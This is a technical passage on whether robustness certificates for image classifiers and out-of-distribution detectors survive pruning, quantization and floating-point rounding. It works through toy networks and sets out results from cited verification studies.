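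Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use L to detect altered inputs. Suppose a valid picture's predicted class leads by q, and an attack makes a different class lead by q′. The gap between the two classes has moved by at least q + q′, so

q + q′ ≤ √2 · L · ε

where ε is the l2 budget. The detector does not know q, but q cannot be negative. If it rejects every input whose lead is at most √2 · L · ε, it catches every successful attack within the budget.

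The rule also rejects many valid pictures. On a CIFAR-10 network with L = 1, it rejected 10.5% of clean photographs at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. For ordinary networks, whose global constant is too large to be useful, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one from the input and a slightly altered copy. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, this method detected all the attacks they tried but also rejected about 30% of clean photographs. About three-quarters of the detections met the conditions for a certificate. Checking those conditions requires the original picture, so users of the detector cannot know which rejections have a certificate. Their faster version took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 3.8 seconds for a smoothing detector with 576 noisy copies.

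This guarantee is for altered valid pictures. Zhang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that changes the label of a picture the classifier originally got right. The inequality holds for any starting picture, so the rule would also reject an altered OOD picture whose label changes. But an OOD attacker can keep the label and raise its lead. With L = 1 and a budget of 0.3, the rule rejects pictures with leads up to 0.42. It would reject an OOD picture classified as a frog with a lead of 0.3, but accept it if an attack raised that lead to 0.5.

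## Whether a guarantee survives pruning and rounding

A certificate applies to one particular set of weights. Pruning or rounding produces a different network, for which the old limit may be false. The toy network shows how easily this happens:

h₁ = max(0, 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂)

f₁ = 1.2h₁ − 0.4h₂

f₂ = −1.0h₁ + 0.6h₂

For the input (0.5, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, interval bound propagation (IBP) proved that confidence is at most 0.598. Now round every weight to the nearest 0.5:

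h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5x₁ + x₂)

f₁ = h₁ − 0.5h₂

f₂ = −h₁ + 0.5h₂

At (0.4, 0.6), which is within the budget, the hidden units are 0.1 and 0.8 and the logits are −0.3 and 0.3. Class 2 gets a probability of 0.646, so the old certificate is false. Deleting a single weight, the 0.3, also breaks it:

| Network | Confidence at (0.5, 0.5) | True maximum within the budget | Recomputed IBP limit |
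|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.598 |
| Rounded to the nearest 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.646 | 0.668 |
| Weight 0.3 pruned | 0.537 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

The example is somewhat biased against compression. The original logits are equal at (0.5, 0.5), so any change in the gap between them raises confidence there. At other inputs, compression could lower confidence, and the only way to know which has happened is to check the compressed network. That check takes little compute with IBP, so there is little reason to rely on the old certificate.

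### A bound on the rounding error

The old certificate can still give a valid limit if it allows for the largest error that rounding could cause. The derivation needs only algebra. If neighbouring levels are s apart, rounding to the nearest level changes each weight by at most s/2. For a unit with inputs xⱼ, the output therefore moves by at most

(s/2) · Σ |xⱼ|

A ReLU cannot increase this error. In the toy network, s is 0.5 and the inputs add up to at most 1.2 within the budget, so each hidden unit moves by at most 0.30.

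The next layer has rounded weights of its own and also receives inputs that are already wrong. If h is the original input to that layer, ĥ the input after rounding, and Ŵ the rounded version of the weights W, the output changes by

Ŵĥ − Wh = (Ŵ − W)h + Ŵ(ĥ − h)

The first term is new error, which the same rule limits. The second is old error multiplied by the layer's weights. Suppose each layer adds at most c of new error, and the absolute weights feeding any one unit add up to at most A. After L layers, the error is at most

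c · (1 + A + A² + … + A^(L−1))

With c = 0.01 and A = 2, this is 0.31 after five layers and 10.2 after ten. An error of 10 in the logits would make any limit on confidence useless. If the network also rounds its activations to the nearest level, c grows by half the activation step.

For the toy network, the new error in the logit gap is at most 0.5 · (0.38 + 0.66) = 0.52, where 0.38 and 0.66 are the largest original values of the hidden units. The old error adds at most (2 + 1) · 0.30 = 0.90. Adding both to the old gap limit of 0.396 gives 1.816, so confidence is at most 0.86. This limit is valid but much looser than the recomputed 0.668. With 8-bit weights, the levels would be about 0.009 apart, and the same calculation would raise the confidence limit from 0.598 to just 0.604.

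Pruning works the same way, except that a deleted weight changes by its full size. Deleting the 0.3 weight moves h₂ by at most 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18, which gives a limit of 0.640, compared with 0.626 when recomputed.

### How often quantization breaks a proof

These worst-case errors rarely occur all at once, so experiments are needed to find out how many certificates fail. In *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) used a tool called DLV to certify pictures for small fully connected networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. DLV alters a picture's pixels in fixed steps, lists the resulting pictures within a given distance of the original, and certifies the original if the network classifies them all correctly. The researchers then rounded the networks to eight bits, without retraining, and tested them on the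 same altered pictures.

The 8-bit network classified every altered version correctly for 98.63% to 99.69% of the certified pictures, depending on the dataset and the size of the changes. The lowest rate was on CIFAR-10, where 2,737 of 2,775 pictures passed.

These figures are upper limits on the share of guarantees that survived. A wrong answer disproves a guarantee, but a network that passes could still fail elsewhere in the region, because DLV chose the altered versions to cover the region for the original network. The 8-bit network got only one altered version wrong for each picture that failed. Such isolated failures are easy to miss, so a finer search might have found more.

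Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, checked the quantized networks exactly. They translated the integer arithmetic of a digit classifier with 890 neurons into a logic problem, and a solver either found an attack or proved that none existed. The attacker could change each pixel by one or two of its 256 grey levels. The original network was provably robust for 223 of the 244 pictures on which every check finished in time. These are the results after rounding:

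| Bits | Accuracy without attack | Guarantees that failed | Guarantees still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 61 | 73% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 16 | 93% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 7 | 97% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 1 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 1 | 99.6% |

The original network's accuracy was 94.7%, so most of the failures at six bits are probably ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures. At eight bits, the survival rate is a little lower than Duncan and colleagues found. This could be because the exact solver can find attacks that a fixed list of pictures would miss, or because this network lost more accuracy from rounding, and the two causes are hard to separate.

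Rounding a network's numbers to more bits does not always make it more robust. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a tiny network that is robust at a certain input with one or three binary digits after the point, but not with two. This happens because rounding errors do not shrink steadily as digits are added. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. They saw the same effect in the digit classifier, where some pictures were safe at seven bits but open to attack at nine and ten. Certifying a version with more bits therefore does not guarantee that the deployed version is robust.

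Exact checking took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes per picture at eight bits and almost 9 hours at ten. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) speeds up the solver by several orders of magnitude, but also proves that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard when the conditions on inputs and outputs concern individual bits. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and so probably much harder than verifying an ordinary ReLU network.

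### Interval bounds for integer networks

IBP avoids most of this computation by accepting looser limits. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to networks that round their weights and activations. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP can apply it to just the two ends of a range, as it does with a ReLU. If a layer rounds down to multiples of 0.1, a range from 0.12 to 0.38 becomes 0.1 to 0.3. But rounding can widen a narrow range, as when 0.19 to 0.21 becomes 0.1 to 0.2.

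Training on these bounds uses the straight-through estimator to get gradients past the rounding. The table shows the accuracy of 8-bit networks without an attack, and the share of test pictures they provably classify correctly when each pixel value can change by up to 1/255 or 4/255. The three CIFAR-10 networks differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

| Dataset | No attack | Certified at 1/255 | Certified at 4/255 |
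|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Clothing | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weakest decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The best earlier figures at 4/255 were 53% for digits and 36% for clothing, from smaller networks not trained to suit a verifier. On CIFAR-10, the method produced either a usable classifier or a certified one, but not both. Lechner and colleagues traced this to the limited range of the integers. During training, the interval bounds reach the smallest or largest value that eight bits can hold, even when the activations do not. The gradient is then zero, so training on the bounds stalls.

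Quantization does have one theoretical advantage. A region around a quantized picture contains finitely many pictures. Lechner and colleagues proved that a verifier can therefore always reach the correct answer by splitting the region into smaller pieces until it has either shown each piece to be safe or found an attack. In practice, with 20 seconds per picture, splitting only reduced the share of undecided clothing pictures at 4/255 from 19.2% to 18.5%, so nearly all the benefit came from the training.

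### Why pruning can tighten a bound without lowering confidence

Pruning makes intervals narrower, because IBP computes their radii from the absolute values of the weights, and deleting a weight can only shrink them. In the toy network, deleting the weight of 0.3 reduces the radius of h₂ from 0.11 to 0.08 and the radius of the logit gap from 0.396 to 0.366. But it also moves the centre of the gap from 0 to 0.15, so the network is more confident at the centre of the interval, and the largest possible gap rises to 0.516.

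*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves a theorem of this kind for reinforcement learning. It limits how much reward an attacker can take from a controller by altering what the controller observes. The limit is proportional to a product with one factor for each layer's weight matrix W:

min{ ‖W‖_F , √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞) }

Here ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column, and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest in any row. Deleting a weight cannot increase any of these, so pruning cannot worsen the limit.

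The theorem supports less than the paper's title suggests, because its upper limit can fall while the quantity it limits rises. A layer with outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ multiplies the length of every input change by 1.41. If pruning deletes the −1, the outputs become x₁ + x₂ and x₁, and the layer can multiply the length of a change by as much as 1.62. The theorem's upper limit on this factor drops from 2 to 1.73. The theorem also limits only how much the output can change, so it does not rule out a higher starting confidence, as in the toy network.

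Experiments show the same difference between being robust and being easy to certify. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, pruned a seven-layer network in several rounds, resetting the remaining weights and retraining after each one. They certified every pruned network from scratch, so the results do not show whether old guarantees survive. These are their results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using the pruning method that gave the highest certified accuracy for each kind of training:

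| Training | Network | No attack | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Full | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 35% of channels left | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
| On certified bounds | Full | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| On certified bounds | 21% of weights left | 62.2% | – | 51.2% |

With adversarial training, pruning raised certified accuracy by 24.5 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 19. The verifier could prove more about the pruned network, even though that network was less robust in practice, partly because checking it took less time. The verifier had 300 seconds per picture and used 279 on average for the full network, but only 73 for the pruned one.

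The verifier spends most of that time on unstable units, whose input range includes zero, so it must consider both the on and off cases. Pruning reduced the number of these units. Li and colleagues point out that a network with no unstable units would be a linear function, easy to certify but a poor classifier.

When networks were trained on certified bounds, pruning improved accuracy with and without a certificate. This is better evidence that sparsity can help, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues certified only 200 images, and they compared the best network from successive rounds of pruning with a single full network, which favours pruning. At 8/255, the gain was only 2.2 points.

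### Rounding in ordinary networks

Even an uncompressed network rounds its calculations, because floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits. In the usual 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs more digits than the format can store. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the right answer. Most proofs assume the network uses exact real numbers.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can produce false certificates. They tested an exact verifier on small networks that classify digits and CIFAR-10 images. They dimmed a picture until the verifier could only just certify it, then took the altered version closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it, looking for one where a rounding error would change the predicted class. They tried this on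 64 pictures, computing the network's output in five different ways, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases.

That rate applies only to pictures adjusted to lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts. A looser verifier certified none of the adjusted digits, so its slack prevented false certificates there. Slack does not always prevent them, since Jia and Rinard also built a network for which the looser verifier gave a false certificate.

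In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured the problem for certificates that use a Lipschitz constant. For three normally trained networks with 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for changes with an l2 length of about 0.000002 or less. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates occurred at lengths of 0.0004 to 0.009, still well below the budgets of 0.141 to 0.3 normally used for these networks. At those budgets, an attack on the 32-bit networks found no false certificates for ordinary test pictures.

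The outcome changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray altered the three networks to magnify rounding errors while barely affecting their accuracy, and found false certificates at the normal budgets for 0.25% to 7.9% of the certified test pictures. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) also shows that a network can behave well in exact arithmetic and badly on particular hardware, partly because different hardware adds numbers in different orders. A certificate that ignores the deployed arithmetic is therefore weak protection when the network comes from an untrusted source.

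Murray's solution resembles the rounding bound derived above. A network that rounds has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump between two almost identical inputs. So Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the output for any input within the budget. The certifier takes milliseconds per picture and rejects every certificate that the attacks had disproved. It loses few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10.

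Quantizing a network before certifying it can make the certificate more trustworthy, although quantizing it afterward can invalidate the certificate. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no number exceeds the available range. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, large enough that rounding the result removes any floating-point error. The verifier and the deployed network would then compute exactly the same function.

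### Compressing a certified OOD detector

None of these studies certifies an OOD detector. The consequences below follow from the detectors' formulas, not from experiments.

GOOD's certificate covers the whole network, so any compression requires computing the bounds again. ProoD's limit on confidence does not depend on the classifier, so it holds however heavily the classifier is pruned or quantized. ProoD's certified detector is small, so leaving it uncompressed may be acceptable.

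The guaranteed AUROC can still fall, because it also depends on confidence in valid pictures. In the earlier ProoD example, a valid picture with a joint confidence of 0.50 provably outranked an OOD picture limited to 0.37. If compression lowers the classifier's confidence in the valid picture from 90% to 60%, its joint confidence drops to 0.35. That is below the OOD picture's limit, so the ranking of that pair is no longer guaranteed.

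Compressing the detector itself could also remove ProoD's protection far from the data, because that protection relies on negative weights in the last layer. The toy detector has the score 3 − 2h₁ − 2h₂. In the direction (1, −1), only h₁ is on, so the score falls as the input moves outward. If pruning deletes the weight on h₁, the score stays at 3 however far the input moves, and the detector still assigns a 95% probability that the input is valid. Rounding a small negative weight to zero would have the same effect.

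Randomized smoothing can be applied after any compression, because its theorem requires only a score between 0 and 1. The limit on how fast the average score changes depends on the noise, not the network. Rounding the noisy picture to whole pixel values also preserves the guarantee, because the rounding counts as the first step of the network.

The average score does depend on the weights, so the samples must come from the compressed model. In the earlier smoothing example, an average of 0.2 gave a certified limit of 0.33. If pruning raises the average to 0.3, the correct limit is 0.45. Lechner and colleagues note that IntRS, an earlier method that applies smoothing to quantized networks, covers only l2 changes and that its guarantee is statistical.

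An existing smoothing certificate can reduce the number of new samples needed to certify the compressed model. Suppose the score is 1 when the detector accepts a noisy copy of the input and 0 when it rejects it. The average scores of the original and compressed models cannot differ by more than the share of noisy copies on which they disagree. If they agree on all of 1,000 random copies, that share is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. Adding 0.007 to the old upper limit on the average score therefore gives a valid limit for the compressed model, although the error probabilities of the two tests add up. Estimating the new average directly from 1,000 copies, with the margin used earlier, would mean adding about 0.059 to the estimate.
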